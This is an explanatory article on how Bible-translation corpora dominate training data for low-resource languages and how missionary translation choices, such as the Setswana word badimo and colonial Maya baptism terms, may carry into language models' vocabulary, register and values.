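# How religious translation corpora shape language models in low-resource languages

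## Why scripture is the largest text in many languages

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little text on the internet. In well over a thousand of them, the largest body of digital text is a translation of the Bible, often alongside other religious publications. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, learn a language from whatever text developers can collect in it. Christian organisations produced most of the text available in these languages to spread or support their faith. Developers therefore rely heavily on scripture data, meaning translations of sacred texts used to train or test models, when they build models for small languages.

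### How a model learns a language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers but far more digital text than many African languages with millions. The shortage often starts well before anyone thinks about AI. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points to "much more basic digital foundations" that have to exist before a training dataset can. For instance, the language needs a settled spelling, a font and a keyboard.

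Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model processes a huge amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook). A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. This procedure cannot distinguish how people speak a language from how one book in it is written. If the verb for "say" appears in the training text mostly with God or a prophet as its subject, the model learns to predict that pattern.

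Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, for one language or one task. Developers usually add a small language to a translation system by fine-tuning a model that already handles many languages on a few thousand sentences of the new one.

A model can also draw on text in related languages. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a Galician word that appears rarely or never in a system's training data. If Spanish has a similar word, the system can use what it learned from its much larger supply of Spanish text. So a model whose only text in some language is the Bible may still write things in that language that it did not learn from the Bible. How much it can transfer depends on whether it was trained on a closely related language, and many languages have no well-resourced relative.

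Translation systems learn from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts in two or more languages matched sentence by sentence or verse by verse. The large European languages have big collections such as Europarl, which is drawn from the proceedings of the European Parliament and has between 400,000 and 2 million sentences in each of 21 languages. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026), a paper on a language of north-east India, uses 38,336 sentence pairs. About 31,000 rows of its spreadsheet are Bible verses, and the rest are stories and conversation. The paper describes parallel Bibles as a "resource of last resort" because their vocabulary, register and sentence structure differ so much from everyday language.

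Domain is the subject matter and setting that a text comes from, such as scripture, news or daily conversation. Register is the level and style of language suited to a situation, such as solemn, formal or colloquial. Translating the Bible into plain modern speech changes its register but not its domain, because the text is still about kings, flocks and sacrifices. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024), a paper on the ethics of using religious texts in language technology, repeats an example from earlier researchers that parallel Bibles will help a system learn to translate "arise!" and "Cain fought with Abel".

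### Scoring a translation

Researchers mostly score translation systems automatically. They keep some sentence pairs out of the training data, have the system translate one side, and measure how much its output overlaps with the human translation, called the reference. The chrF score counts shared runs of characters, and BLEU counts shared runs of words. Both range from 0 to 100.

Jurafsky and Martin work through chrF with the reference "witness for the past," and the output "witness of the past,". Drop the spaces and keep the comma, and the reference has 18 characters and the output 17. All 17 characters of the output match characters in the reference. Of its 16 pairs of neighbouring characters, 13 match. Precision, the share of the output that matches the reference, is the average of 17/17 and 13/16, which is 0.906. Recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers, is the average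 of 17/18 and 13/17, which is 0.855. The formula then combines the two, giving recall twice the weight:

chrF = (5 × 0.906 × 0.855) / (4 × 0.906 + 0.855) ≈ 0.86

That is 86 on the 100-point scale. The output "past witness" gets 62. (Real scoring uses longer runs, typically up to six characters.)

The same sentence scores much lower on BLEU. Ignoring the comma, three of the output's four words appear in the reference, as does one of its three word pairs, "the past", but no sequence of three or four words does. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares, so one zero makes the whole score zero. In practice, BLEU pools the counts over an entire test set, where zeros are rare. It also penalizes output that is too short. BLEU works less well for languages that build long words from many parts, because one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong. Many low-resource languages build words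 this way, which is a good reason to look at chrF first.

Neither score measures register directly. A translation that gets every fact right but sounds like a sermon loses points only where its letters or words differ from the reference. The choice of test sentences matters even more. If researchers train a system on some Bible verses and test it on others, a high score shows that it translates Bible verses well, but not whether it can translate a text message.

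### What makes the Bible so convenient

Building a parallel corpus from ordinary documents requires working out which sentences correspond, because translators split sentences, merge them and leave things out. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from *Le Petit Prince*, two English sentences match a single French one, and another French sentence has no English equivalent. Software scores the possible matches and searches for the best overall arrangement, but it makes mistakes.

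The Bible makes most of this work unnecessary because its verses are already numbered. Genesis 1:3 is the verse about light in English, French and German, so the translations can be matched by verse number. *Targum* (2026), a paper presenting a corpus of New Testament translations, calls this "de facto" sentence-level alignment. A verse can hold two sentences or half of one, but the match is close enough. The numbering also links every translation to every other, so a collection in 833 languages yields, in principle, 346,528 language pairs. *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022), a study of translation into low-resource languages, notes that for several of these languages the Bible is the only parallel text with any other language.

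The Bible is also long for a single book. *Relationship of the language distance to English ability of a country* (2022), which used 100 translations to train a model, puts the Old and New Testaments together at about 800,000 English words, compared with about 100,000 for an ordinary novel. That is tiny by the standards of English pretraining data, but it is a lot of text for a language with no newspaper or Wikipedia.

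Quality is another reason to use scripture. As early as 1999, according to Hutchinson, researchers cited the great care that translators take over it. For many languages, the alternative is text that software has collected from the web, and Jurafsky and Martin cite a manual audit in which less than half of the sentences in many such collections were acceptable. Care here means fidelity to the source text and good grammar, so the translation may still not resemble the way people talk.

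Scripture is less free to use than is usually claimed. Many old translations are in the public domain, but most newer ones carry a licence, which may restrict what developers do with a text even if it lets anyone read and copy it. In *Open but Incompatible*, van Gassen (2026) audited the licences of more than twenty families of African-language corpora and concluded that a "NoDerivs" clause, which forbids altered versions, rules out annotation and tokenisation (splitting text into tokens), the first step in any training program. If van Gassen is right, model developers are not free to use much of the scripture that is supposedly open.

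### The translators and their output

The most important organisations in Bible translation include SIL, Wycliffe Bible Translators and the United Bible Societies. SIL, founded in 1934 as the Summer Institute of Linguistics and now called SIL Global, is an evangelical Christian organisation that documents languages, promotes literacy and translates the Bible. Some anthropologists and governments have long criticised its mission. SIL's founder, William Cameron Townsend, set up Wycliffe in 1942 as a separate organisation for translation and missionary work. The United Bible Societies, a worldwide network that works across Christian denominations, says it has provided more than 70% of the world's complete Bibles.

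The Jehovah's Witnesses, the fourth, run a translation programme with thousands of volunteers. Their New World Translation exists in whole or in part in more than 340 languages, and their website has material in more than 1,100, according to a statement reported in Peoples Gazette's *Bible-based information translated into 26 Nigerian languages* (2026). Much of that material is magazine articles and videos rather than scripture. It became important to language technology in 2019, when Agić and Vulić's *JW300* released a parallel corpus of 109 million sentences in more than 300 languages, taken mainly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. The Jehovah's Witnesses had not given permission. Hutchinson reports that Masakhane, a grassroots African research network, trained translation models on the corpus until it received legal advice in 2023 that this breached copyright, and that the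 Jehovah's Witnesses then refused its request for permission. OPUS, the main public library of parallel texts, has since removed JW300.

The number of languages with a complete Bible is growing quickly. Wycliffe Bible Translators announced the 800th in June 2026. The first 400 took more than 1,900 years, and the next 400 took 28 years. Mbah reported in *Wycliffe celebrates ‘remarkable moment’ as Bible translation advances at rapid pace* that the total had reached 807 by 30 September. Another 1,844 languages had a New Testament, and 1,519 had shorter portions. Wycliffe Bible Translators (2026) counts each language in only one category, so these figures add up to 4,170 languages with some scripture, out of roughly 7,400. Translators were working in 4,414 languages, many of which already have part of the Bible.

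Most of the 4,170 languages have no complete Old Testament, and the New Testament alone is about a quarter of the Bible's verses. A printed Gospel must also be digitized before a model can use it. The Digital Bible Library, a shared store of electronic texts, held translations in 2,444 languages at the start of 2026, according to United Bible Societies' *Translation Statistics Report 2025* (2026).

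### The eBible corpus

Researchers have been gathering these translations for decades. A parallel Bible corpus from 1999 covered 13 languages, one from 2015 covered 100, and one that Johns Hopkins University compiled in 2020 covered more than 1,600, though its compilers did not release it publicly. The largest open collection with a detailed description is eBible, which Åkerman, Baines and colleagues, several of whom work at SIL, present in *The eBible Corpus* (2023). The collection has 1,009 full or partial Bible translations in 833 languages from 75 language families. About a quarter of the translations are in languages spoken mainly in Papua New Guinea.

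The corpus stores each translation as a plain text file of 41,899 lines, with one verse to a line. The same line number holds the same verse in every file, so aligning translations takes little work. To produce this format, the team reconciled six traditions of numbering verses and marked the places where a translator had run several verses together. They also made 3.3 million small corrections to characters, such as replacing a Latin letter with the Cyrillic one that looks identical.

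Åkerman and colleagues describe the translations as available under Creative Commons "or similarly permissive" licences. By their own count, the licences for 699 of the 1,009 translations forbid both commercial use and altered versions, and those for 106 more forbid only altered versions. On van Gassen's reading, about four-fifths of the corpus is off limits for the use its makers intended.

The aim was to speed up Bible translation, and the benchmark tasks follow the order in which translation teams usually work. One task trains a model on the Gospel of Mark, often the first book a team finishes, and tests it on Matthew. Another trains on the New Testament without Romans and Revelation, which are hard to translate and tend to come late, and tests on those two books. For most tasks, the team fine-tuned NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, and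 added a code for any language it didn't already cover.

Training and testing on scripture is well suited to this purpose, because a team drafting Matthew wants output that resembles Mark. Problems arise when other developers use the same verses to build a general translator or a chatbot. Hutchinson places this change of purpose at the centre of the ethical problem.

### Four ways scripture could affect a model

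The most obvious way scripture might affect a language model is through vocabulary. The Bible has words for ox, leper and covenant but none for vaccine or password. A model that learned a language from it might lack everyday words, or might use a common word in the special sense that translators gave it. Researchers can use fieldwork and mission archives to find out how translators changed a word's meaning, and they can audit datasets to measure how much of a model's text is scripture. To see the effect in a model, they have to train one on scripture and test it on ordinary sentences, ideally against a second model trained on other text.

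Register is harder to measure with numbers. A model might know all the right words and still answer a question about bus times in the style of scripture. The most direct evidence comes from reading model output for leakage, which is scripture wording that nothing in the input calls for (some papers call it contamination). Surveys of speakers also help, since speakers can tell immediately when a sentence sounds religious.

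Hutchinson starts from the premise that models tend to reproduce the cultural values in their training data. This is plausible but far from certain for scripture in a small language, because the same model has usually learned from much more English. One way to test it is to train the same model with and without the religious text and ask both versions the same moral questions. This is better than comparing one model's answers in two languages, which can't settle the question because the languages differ in much besides their share of scripture.

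The effect of religious text on safety behaviour, chiefly whether a model refuses harmful requests, is even harder to isolate. Developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other major languages, and it may carry over poorly to the rest. A language whose digital text is mostly religious nearly always has little text of any kind. If a model gives dangerous answers in such a language, the cause could be the scarcity, the religious content or both. Comparing the language with English cannot separate these causes. Researchers would need to compare languages that have equally little text but differ in how much of it is religious.

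## How missionary translation changes words and ways of speaking

Translators change the language they translate into. They choose which dialect to write down, make up words and give old ones new senses, and some of these choices last for centuries. A model trained on scripture therefore learns a version of the language that missionaries and their local assistants have already changed. Anthropologists and historians have traced these changes closely in a few languages.

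### When a language has no word for it

When a language has no word for a concept, a translator can borrow a foreign word, coin a new one or extend the meaning of an existing one. The British missionary Robert Moffat borrowed freely in his 1840 New Testament in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The glossary in Mothoagae's *The 1840 translation of the Gospel of Luke* (2024) lists *aletara* for altar, *baengeli* for angels and *senagogeñ* for synagogue. It also lists *tu*, *thri* and *faev*, although Setswana has its own words for two, three and five.

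Translators usually build new words from familiar parts. Those working in Hdi, a language of Cameroon, noticed that almost every verb had forms ending in *i*, *a* and *u*, but that the verb for "love" had only *dvi* and *dva*. The missing form, *dvu*, would have meant loving someone no matter what, and the translators concluded that this was how God loves people. Wycliffe Canada, a translation organisation, tells this story about its own work in *5 Reasons Why Google Can’t Translate the Bible*, so it has an interest in presenting the outcome favourably.

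The same article has a plainer example of stretching a word. Chuka, a language of Kenya, has no word for "ambassador", which Paul calls himself in Ephesians 6:20. The translators asked people in the community, who suggested the words for "spy", "spokesman", "messenger" and "representative". The team chose "messenger". It works in the verse, but a messenger only carries a message, while an ambassador also has some authority to act for whoever sent him. In a parallel corpus, the English "ambassador" is now paired with the Chuka word for "messenger". A translation system that learned the word only from this verse could translate "the French ambassador" in a news story as "the French messenger".

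The Chuka team was doing roughly what Eugene Nida, a linguist at the American Bible Society, recommended in the 1960s and called dynamic equivalence. A translation is dynamically equivalent if its readers respond to it much as the first readers responded to the original. Formal equivalence means keeping as much of the source's wording and grammar as possible. Nida liked an English version of Romans in which Paul tells Christians to shake hands, where the Greek tells them to greet each other with a holy kiss. Nobody can check how first-century readers responded, so in practice translators decide what a passage should convey and then check whether the translation conveys it.

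Wycliffe Canada describes such a check in Mbe, a language of Nigeria. The team had translated the newborn Jesus's manger as an *ókpáng*, a traditional cradle. Every Mbe mother wants an *ókpáng* for her baby, so the scene no longer conveyed poverty. A translator suggested the word for the worn-out basket that people feed animals from, and the new version visibly moved listeners when the team read it aloud in the villages.

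Bible translators acknowledge that translation changes words and ways of speaking. In *What do we mean when we say something is "in the Bible"?*, Zetzsche (2025) argues that exact transfer between two languages is impossible, and that translators reach equivalence only by altering some elements and adding new ones. In one of his examples, a team translating into Ngbaka, a language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, first rendered "forgive" with a word that means to forgive and forget. The team dropped the word after its Ngbaka speakers objected that people, unlike God, can't forget.

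Borrowing is the easiest of these choices to detect. Anyone searching Moffat's text for English loanwords will find *senagogeñ*. The word for "messenger" is used in an unusual sense in the Chuka New Testament, but a search won't reveal this because the word looks the same as it does everywhere else.

### Yucatec Maya in the colonial archive

In the sixteenth century, Franciscan missionaries began converting the Maya of Yucatán, in what is now south-eastern Mexico. In *Converting Words* (2010), the anthropologist William Hanks followed the Maya language through the first two hundred years of Spanish rule. His sources were dictionaries, grammars, catechisms, land documents, petitions and the Books of Chilam Balam, which are chronicles and prophecies that Maya authors wrote and the Church banned. Hanks tracked the same expressions through all of these sources, whereas linguists normally study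 the dictionaries, theologians the catechisms and historians the land documents, as Boidin (2017) points out in a review of the book.

*The space of translation* (Hanks, 2014) gives two Maya phrases that missionaries used for baptism, both from a colonial dictionary. One, "enter water", describes the rite. Maya speakers already used that phrase for a leaky roof, so the dictionary keeps the Spanish word *sacramento* beside it to prevent confusion. The other, "twice birth", describes what the rite is supposed to achieve, and the missionaries also used it for the resurrection of Christ. A Maya convert who learned this phrase also learned to see baptism as a kind of resurrection, an idea that a Spanish speaker would have needed a priest to explain.

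| Maya expression | Literal meaning | Christian or colonial use |
|---|---|---|
| *caa put çihil* | twice birth | baptism, resurrection |
| *oc haa* | enter water | baptism |
| *oc çah ba* | make oneself enter | conversion |
| *oces ta uol* | make it enter your heart | believe |
| *chochkeban* | untie sin | absolution |
| *okotba than* | weeping for oneself in speech | petition, plea for forgiveness, prayer |

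Hanks calls this commensuration, which means redescribing in grammatical Maya whatever the Spanish words stood for. He infers from the texts how the missionaries chose their translations. They assumed that every Spanish expression could have an adequate Maya counterpart. They reused a small stock of roots, which is why *oc*, "enter", appears in the words for baptism, conversion and belief, and they kept the parts of each compound easy to recognise. They fixed the meaning of a new expression by putting it into prayers. If two phrases were equally accurate, they chose the more beautiful one.

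Changing how people talk takes more than a dictionary. In another review of *Converting Words*, Urban (2011) stresses repetition: Maya people in the mission towns recited prayers and catechism, confessed and listened to sermons until the phrases became habit. The phrases then spread outside the church through the town governments, which did their business in Maya and whose scribes had learned to write at the missions. Hanks finds that by the late colonial period, the missionaries' Maya appeared in every kind of text that Maya authors wrote.

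His most telling example is a prophecy from one of the banned books. It urges the Itza, a Maya people, to worship the One God who has come from heaven and to believe his word. The passage contains no Spanish and isn't presented as a translation, yet "One God", "in the truth of your heart" and the phrase for believing all appear in the catechism. Someone could remove every Bible and every Spanish loanword from a dataset and still leave this passage in.

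It isn't obvious that anyone should want to remove missionary influence from a language. Hanks argues that, over about two centuries, the translated Maya prayers became originals, because Maya Christians knew no others. A phrase that Franciscans coined in 1580 may be ordinary Maya now. This makes leakage of religious language harder to identify, since a phrase's origin in a catechism does not prove that it sounds religious to speakers today.

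Maya people also used the missionaries' form of Maya for their own purposes. Many of the people who wrote the banned books held senior posts in the missions, where they taught doctrine and led the singing. Maya officials used the vocabulary of confession to petition the Crown against excessive tribute and forced labour. The rebels in the large Maya uprising that began in the mid-nineteenth century also used the missionaries' Maya. *Alphabetic Literacy and Colonial Process in Yucatán* (Hanks, 2015) describes how Maya people took over the alphabet in the same way.

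Boidin accepts most of this but thinks it more likely that influence ran both ways. The missionaries read the Maya texts they confiscated, and may have studied them, so a resemblance between a catechism and a banned book doesn't show which influenced the other. She also suspects that Hanks's framework overstates how completely the missions succeeded and understates how clearly people at the time could see what was being done to them. These objections matter mainly for the claim that mission vocabulary remade written Maya as a whole. They don't affect the baptism phrases, whose origin is fairly secure.

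### Talking about time in Bosavi

Hanks worked mostly from old documents, whereas Bambi Schieffelin could observe similar changes within living memory in Bosavi, a rainforest region of Papua New Guinea where she did long-term fieldwork. *Christianizing Language and the Dis-placement of Culture in Bosavi, Papua New Guinea* (Schieffelin 2014) examines how evangelical missionaries introduced Christianity there and how local people took it up, with particular attention to the mission's ideas about language. The mission prized the local language but, by Schieffelin's account, displaced much of the culture the language had belonged to.

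Some of the earliest new words were secular terms for time. Missions, schools and labour schemes required people to turn up at set times, so Bosavi speakers needed ways to talk about hours, weeks and months. In *Marking Time*, Schieffelin (2000) found that they built these terms from Kaluli, the local language, English, and Tok Pisin, the English-based creole used across Papua New Guinea. People who sided with the mission or the government then used European calendar terms such as "Monday" to set themselves apart from those who didn't.

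Changes to the Tok Pisin New Testament caused a different problem. Its translators first translated "parable" as *tok bokis*, roughly "veiled talk", and later replaced it with *tok piksa*, "picture talk". Bosavi pastors had to interpret both terms in their own language. Veiled talk hides a meaning that the listener must work out, while picture talk is meant to make things clearer, so the change affected how a congregation should listen to the story as well as what to call it. A list of mistranslated words would not show this effect. The effect was also indirect, because the pastors were interpreting a text that was itself a translation.

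Schieffelin's evidence shows clearly who used a new expression, to whom and with what effect, but it comes from one small population. The church arrived there together with schools and paid work, which would probably have brought the new vocabulary of time anyway.

### Ancestors and demons in Setswana

In Setswana religion, *badimo* are the ancestors, who guide and protect their living descendants and receive prayers and sacrifices from them. The biblical scholar Musa Dube found that the missionaries' New Testament uses *badimo* for the demons Jesus drives out of people. Dube's *Consuming a Colonial Cultural Bomb* (1999) examines the word in three passages of Matthew and in the first Setswana dictionaries, and argues that missionaries used Setswana speakers' own language to subordinate them.

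Dube (2015), in *Translating Cultures*, connects the recasting of the ancestors as demons to a difficulty that Moffat himself described. When he told Batswana, the speakers of Setswana, that they were sinners, they replied that "there was not a sinner in the tribe". They judged people by how they treated their family, community and ancestors, and had no notion that everyone is sinful from birth. People without sin have no need of a saviour, and in Dube's view the recasting helped to make the Batswana sinners.

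Readers who revered *badimo* would certainly have noticed that the Bible used the word for evil spirits. Moffat's motive for translating it this way is harder to establish. *The reordering of the Batswana Cosmology in the 1840 English-Setswana New Testament* (Mothoagae, 2018) quotes many contemptuous remarks by Moffat, who called rainmakers the pillars of Satan's kingdom, so deliberate hostility is plausible. But a translator who only needed a word for invisible beings that trouble people might also have chosen *badimo*.

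The wording of the 1840 text is also less clear-cut than the usual summary of the case. Mothoagae prints the Setswana of 1 Corinthians 10:20–21, in which Paul warns against sacrificing to devils. The verses use *Badimoni* three times and *bademoni* once, but never plain *badimo*. Mothoagae takes these forms to be *badimo* with an added ending, a deliberate distortion of a sacred word. A simpler explanation is that *bademoni* could be the English "demon" with the Setswana plural prefix *ba-*, which Moffat also attached to other borrowed words, as in *baengeli* for angels. *Badimoni* could then be a variant spelling. Moffat had transliterated "demon" in his Luke of 1830, which is consistent with this explanation, though Mothoagae finds it puzzling. Dube and Mothoagae discuss different passages, and other editions may have gone further than this one.

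Even if the loanword explanation is right, many readers would have heard *badimo*, the word for ancestors, in *Badimoni*. Similarly, if a tokeniser split *badimoni* into *badimo* and *ni*, the words for ancestors and demons would share a token.

Moffat's word choices did not always disparage Setswana custom. According to Mothoagae, Moffat translated the circumcision of Jesus in Luke 2:21 as *bogwera*, the male initiation rite. The translation therefore described Jesus as undergoing a rite that missionaries condemned.

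Batswana used print to argue back against the missionaries. Dube draws on the letters page of *Mahoko a Becwana*, a Setswana newspaper that the London Missionary Society published from 1883 to 1896. In October 1883 its editor, Alfred Wookey, attacked *bogadi*, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. He called it a shameful practice of buying people and said that God had given Adam a wife without it. Some readers agreed. Baruni Makutle replied that Batswana had learned only from Europeans that a person could be bought. Joseph Molokwane asked how anyone could sell a person who "has a soul in the image of God", drawing on Genesis as Wookey had, but to defend *bogadi*. As Dube says, these correspondents had been to mission schools and were probably Christians, so their views can't be taken as everyone's. But their letters show that people can master the missionaries' vocabulary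 and use it to defend what the missionaries want to abolish.

*Badimo* also kept its older sense of "ancestors". Dube documents readers who used the Setswana Bible for divination, to contact the ancestors it had classed as demons. She also finds that later Bibles and dictionaries moved away from the colonial usage as Batswana took part in writing them. In the acknowledgements of a book published in 2024, Mothoagae thanks *Modimo le Badimo*, God and the ancestors. A model trained on both an early Setswana Bible and present-day Setswana would therefore be trained on two opposed senses of the word, and which one prevailed would depend on the proportion of each source in the training data.

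Birgit Meyer's *Translating the Devil* (1999) describes a comparable case among the Ewe of Ghana, drawing on the archives of a German Pietist mission and fieldwork in the town of Peki. The missionaries adopted *Mawu* as the name of God and taught that the other Ewe gods and spirits were servants of the devil, whom they called *Abosam*. This teaching made the old gods evil but also confirmed that they existed, so the missionaries unintentionally gave them a place in Ewe Christianity. Converts who felt tormented by these gods wanted a church that would drive them out, and Meyer found people leaving the mission's church for Pentecostal churches that did.

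### Dialects, spellings and missing genres

Mission presses also determined which dialects were printed. Moffat worked among the Batlhaping and translated the Bible into their dialect, Setlhaping. His complete Bible of 1857 was the first in any South African language, according to BibleSA's *The Bible in Setswana*, so Setlhaping had a long head start in print over other Setswana dialects.

In parts of South America, missions affected entire languages in this way. Boidin describes how Franciscans and Jesuits in the Río de la Plata region took Guarani, which already had varieties used between groups, and made it the language of religion and government in their territories. Places where people had spoken several languages became largely monolingual. Hanks believes that Yucatán had only one language before the conquest, but Boidin thinks the missions may have produced some of that uniformity.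 She also says that people in Yucatán today often say they don't speak proper Maya, only a mixture, and that Paraguayans say much the same of their Guarani. Centuries of contact with Spanish must account for some of this, but if a developer asks such speakers to judge a model's output, they may still defer to the more bookish version.

Early spellings remain in the data. The language's name is spelled *Secuana* in the 1840 New Testament, *Sechuana* in the 1857 Bible, and *Setswana* today. Moffat's word for God, *Morimo*, is now spelled *Modimo*. A reader adjusts to this within a page, but a program that compares strings of characters treats *Morimo* and *Modimo* as two words, and a model has to learn from context that they are the same. In a language with little text, there may be too few examples for it to do so.

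Grammars had their own bias, because the missionaries who wrote them had learned grammar from Latin. Hanks shows that the first grammarians of Maya emphasized distinctions that matched Latin categories and downplayed those that didn't. For example, Boidin notes that Maya has one "we" that includes the listener and another that doesn't, but the first Franciscan grammars don't state the rule. Their example sentences suggest that the friars knew the language better than their rules show. The omission wasn't inevitable, since a Jesuit grammar of Guarani from about the same time explains the same distinction clearly.

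Ways of speaking that nobody wrote down are harder to recover. The Yucatec archive is unusually rich because Maya town governments kept records in Maya for centuries, but even this archive consists largely of doctrine, law and official complaints. The Church banned the books of prophecy and ritual, and people hardly ever wrote down jokes, gossip or quarrels. Many languages whose main digital text is a New Testament had no town clerks like the Maya ones, and their written record is even narrower.

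### Translated sentences and ordinary speech

Even if a translation used every word in its everyday sense and in a dialect that all speakers share, its sentences would still differ from conversation. *PrOnto* (Gessler, 2023), which builds tests for language models out of New Testament translations, gives several reasons to expect this. Translators sometimes prefer an unnatural phrase because it is closer to the source, they may not know the language well, and the Bible covers a limited range of events.

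Gessler's example of a deliberately unnatural phrase is "I am that I am", God's reply to Moses in Exodus, which is not idiomatic English and probably copies the Hebrew grammar. Moffat's Setswana translation shows how unnatural wording can also be unintended. He had no training in Greek or Hebrew and followed the King James Version closely. He learned Setswana through interpreters, often after a day of manual labour, and recalled that some of them gave him wrong phrases for fun. Mothoagae says the verb Moffat used in the verses about sacrificing to devils means "point to", although Setswana has an expression for making a sacrifice.

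Software can match words across two languages more easily when the translation follows the word order of the original, so a clumsy literal translation may well make a tidier parallel corpus than a graceful one. Freer translations are harder to match. The English Easy-to-Read Version, which Gessler had to use because it came with the linguistic annotations he needed, adds or drops whole clauses. In its account of the healing of a paralysed man, Jesus remarks that there is no proof the man's sins were really forgiven, a sentence with no counterpart in a more literal version. If that verse is paired with a literal translation in another language, a system trained on the pair learns to invent or omit a sentence.

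Missionary translations probably also underuse grammar that depends on the speakers' situation. Hanks points out that Yucatec Maya has different words for "this" and "that" according to whether the speaker can touch the thing, can see it or perceives it only indirectly. English, Spanish and Greek don't mark these distinctions, so the translator has to add them. People at a market stall need these words constantly, but a narrator describing events in Galilee has much less use for them, because neither he nor the reader can see or touch anything there. Even a model trained on an entire Maya New Testament might therefore not learn to use them well.

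The same goes for vocabulary for daily activities. Wycliffe Canada reports that Tzeltal, another Mayan language, has 26 verbs for carrying, including one for carrying on a plate and another for carrying something gripped tightly between two objects. A translator will use only the verbs the stories need, so even an excellent translation will lack the rest.

These are reasons to expect a difference, but Gessler doesn't measure its size. Measuring it for one language would require recordings of conversation, a translation in the same dialect, and counts of features such as sentence length, forms of "this" and "that", and words for addressing a listener. A second set of translated texts, such as health leaflets, would help separate the effects of scripture from those of translation in general.

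### How common the changes are

Hanks writes that translators alter the target language in "all missionary translation". In a weak sense this must be true, since every translator has to find some way to render words like "baptism". It is much less certain that the changes usually go as deep as they did in Yucatán, which had compulsory catechism, scribes from the mission schools and centuries of government conducted in Maya. A language that got its first Gospel ten years ago has had none of these, and its speakers may rarely read the translation.

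Boidin made a brief comparison with Guarani, where missionaries worked under the same empire and Church. They also built Christian terms from recognisable parts and tied them to particular objects and practices, but they made much less effort to limit the number of roots they used. The literature contains little systematic comparison beyond this.

Translation Insights and Perspectives, a database Zetzsche curates for the United Bible Societies, has more than 50,000 records and draws on over 900 languages. It documents how translators rendered terms such as "forgive", often with an English back-translation and the story behind the choice. The database offers plenty of raw material, but Zetzsche set out to collect terms that offer insight, so it contains the ones somebody found interesting. Anthropologists also select their examples, but usually for words that translation harmed, because a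 paper about an unharmed word would be hard to publish. An estimate of how often translation changes a word's meaning would need a random sample of languages, a fixed list of words, and speakers who could say what each word means outside church.

Even that estimate would not apply directly to training data, because older translations are more likely to be out of copyright. The Setswana Bibles of 1857 and 1908 are almost certainly in the public domain, and the one completed in 1970 probably isn't. The main reviser of the 1908 edition was Alfred Wookey, the editor who had wanted Batswana to give up bridewealth. A developer who uses only unrestricted text will therefore tend to get colonial-era wording and miss later translators' corrections.

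## The dispute over missionary linguistics

Disputes over single words such as *badimo* are part of a longer argument about the organisations that produce the translations. Most of that argument concerns SIL, which Dobrin (2021), in *Missionization and Language*, calls the most influential language-focused mission working today. Some critics object to what missions do to the people they work among. Others object mainly to how much secular scholars rely on missions, an objection that now also applies to people who build language models.

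The best-known exchange grew out of a conference in 2005. Lise Dobrin, an anthropologist who had worked in Papua New Guinea, heard speakers praise the records that Spanish priests had made of American languages, but nobody mentioned the SIL members in the audience. Dobrin found that Jeff Good, a linguist who worked in Cameroon, shared her misgivings. (The journalist Michael Erard tells this story in an article quoted in Languagehat's blog post *Missionary Linguistics*.) The two organised a panel at the Linguistic Society of America's 2007 meeting, and the society's journal, *Language*, published the resulting articles in September 2009. The contributors included Kenneth Olson, a linguist and SIL member.

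### Secular linguists and missionary tools

*Endangered Language Linguistics*, a draft of an article by Dobrin and Good, opens with the help they had received from SIL, which included word lists, library access, transport, lodging, and currency exchange at the best rate in town. Linguists everywhere used SIL's fonts and its database program, Shoebox. For many languages, they got their basic facts from *Ethnologue*, SIL's catalogue of the world's languages. Dobrin and Good thought linguistics was the only academic discipline that depended on missionaries in this way.

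Their clearest example is the three-letter code that identifies each language in a database. In 2007 the International Organization for Standardization adopted *Ethnologue*'s codes as the core of a standard, ISO 639-3, and put SIL in charge of updating them. Anyone can request a change, but in the first round only 11 of 266 requests came from outside the missions, and two of those were for invented languages. Over the first three annual rounds, about 15% of requests came from outside. The codes can be politically sensitive. A proposal to give Valencian its own code, separate from Catalan, drew more than a hundred pages of comments and failed.

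Dobrin and Good mostly blamed the universities for linguists' reliance on SIL. A linguist's career depends on publishing original work quickly, and maintaining a catalogue counts for little, while evangelical donors will pay for work in one small community after another. But relying on an organisation with other aims has drawbacks. SIL phased out Shoebox partly to free its programmers for translation work. More seriously, SIL's linguists usually commit ten to twenty years to a language, so SIL starts projects only where the language seems likely to last, whereas the Linguistic Society of America had given the highest priority to the languages closest to extinction.

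Defenders of missionary linguistics usually ask who else would do the work. One commenter at Languagehat pointed to Vanuatu, which kept SIL out for a long time, and said linguists know far less about its languages than about those of Papua New Guinea. Troike (2005), in *SIL's scientific, humanitarian, and educational contributions*, wrote that few linguists or anthropologists had been willing to sacrifice as much as SIL's members. This doesn't really answer Dobrin and Good, who also admired what SIL had done and wanted universities to do more of the work themselves. They thought academics could learn from the missionaries' long relationships with communities.

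### Evangelism and self-determination

The anthropologist Courtney Handman raised a deeper disagreement in the same issue of *Language*. In Hutchinson's summary, SIL treats linguistic and religious identity as separate, and so believes a people can change its religion and still keep what its language means to it. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, holds that sustaining an endangered language also means sustaining the worldview, knowledge and practices that go with it.

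In *Book Review*, Jensen (2018), a mission worker in Cambodia, describes attending a Krung village wake that could support either view. Christians gathered around the casket, sang hymns and listened to a pastor read from the Krung Bible. Behind them, relatives who kept the older religion drank rice wine, joked and gossiped, as people at Krung wakes had done for generations. Yet the hymns had Krung tunes, and the Christians accompanied them on gongs, which almost everyone else in the area had given up playing. Both groups had kept the language, but only the Christians' side of the wake had left any text, because the hymns were in a photocopied hymnbook and nobody was writing down the jokes.

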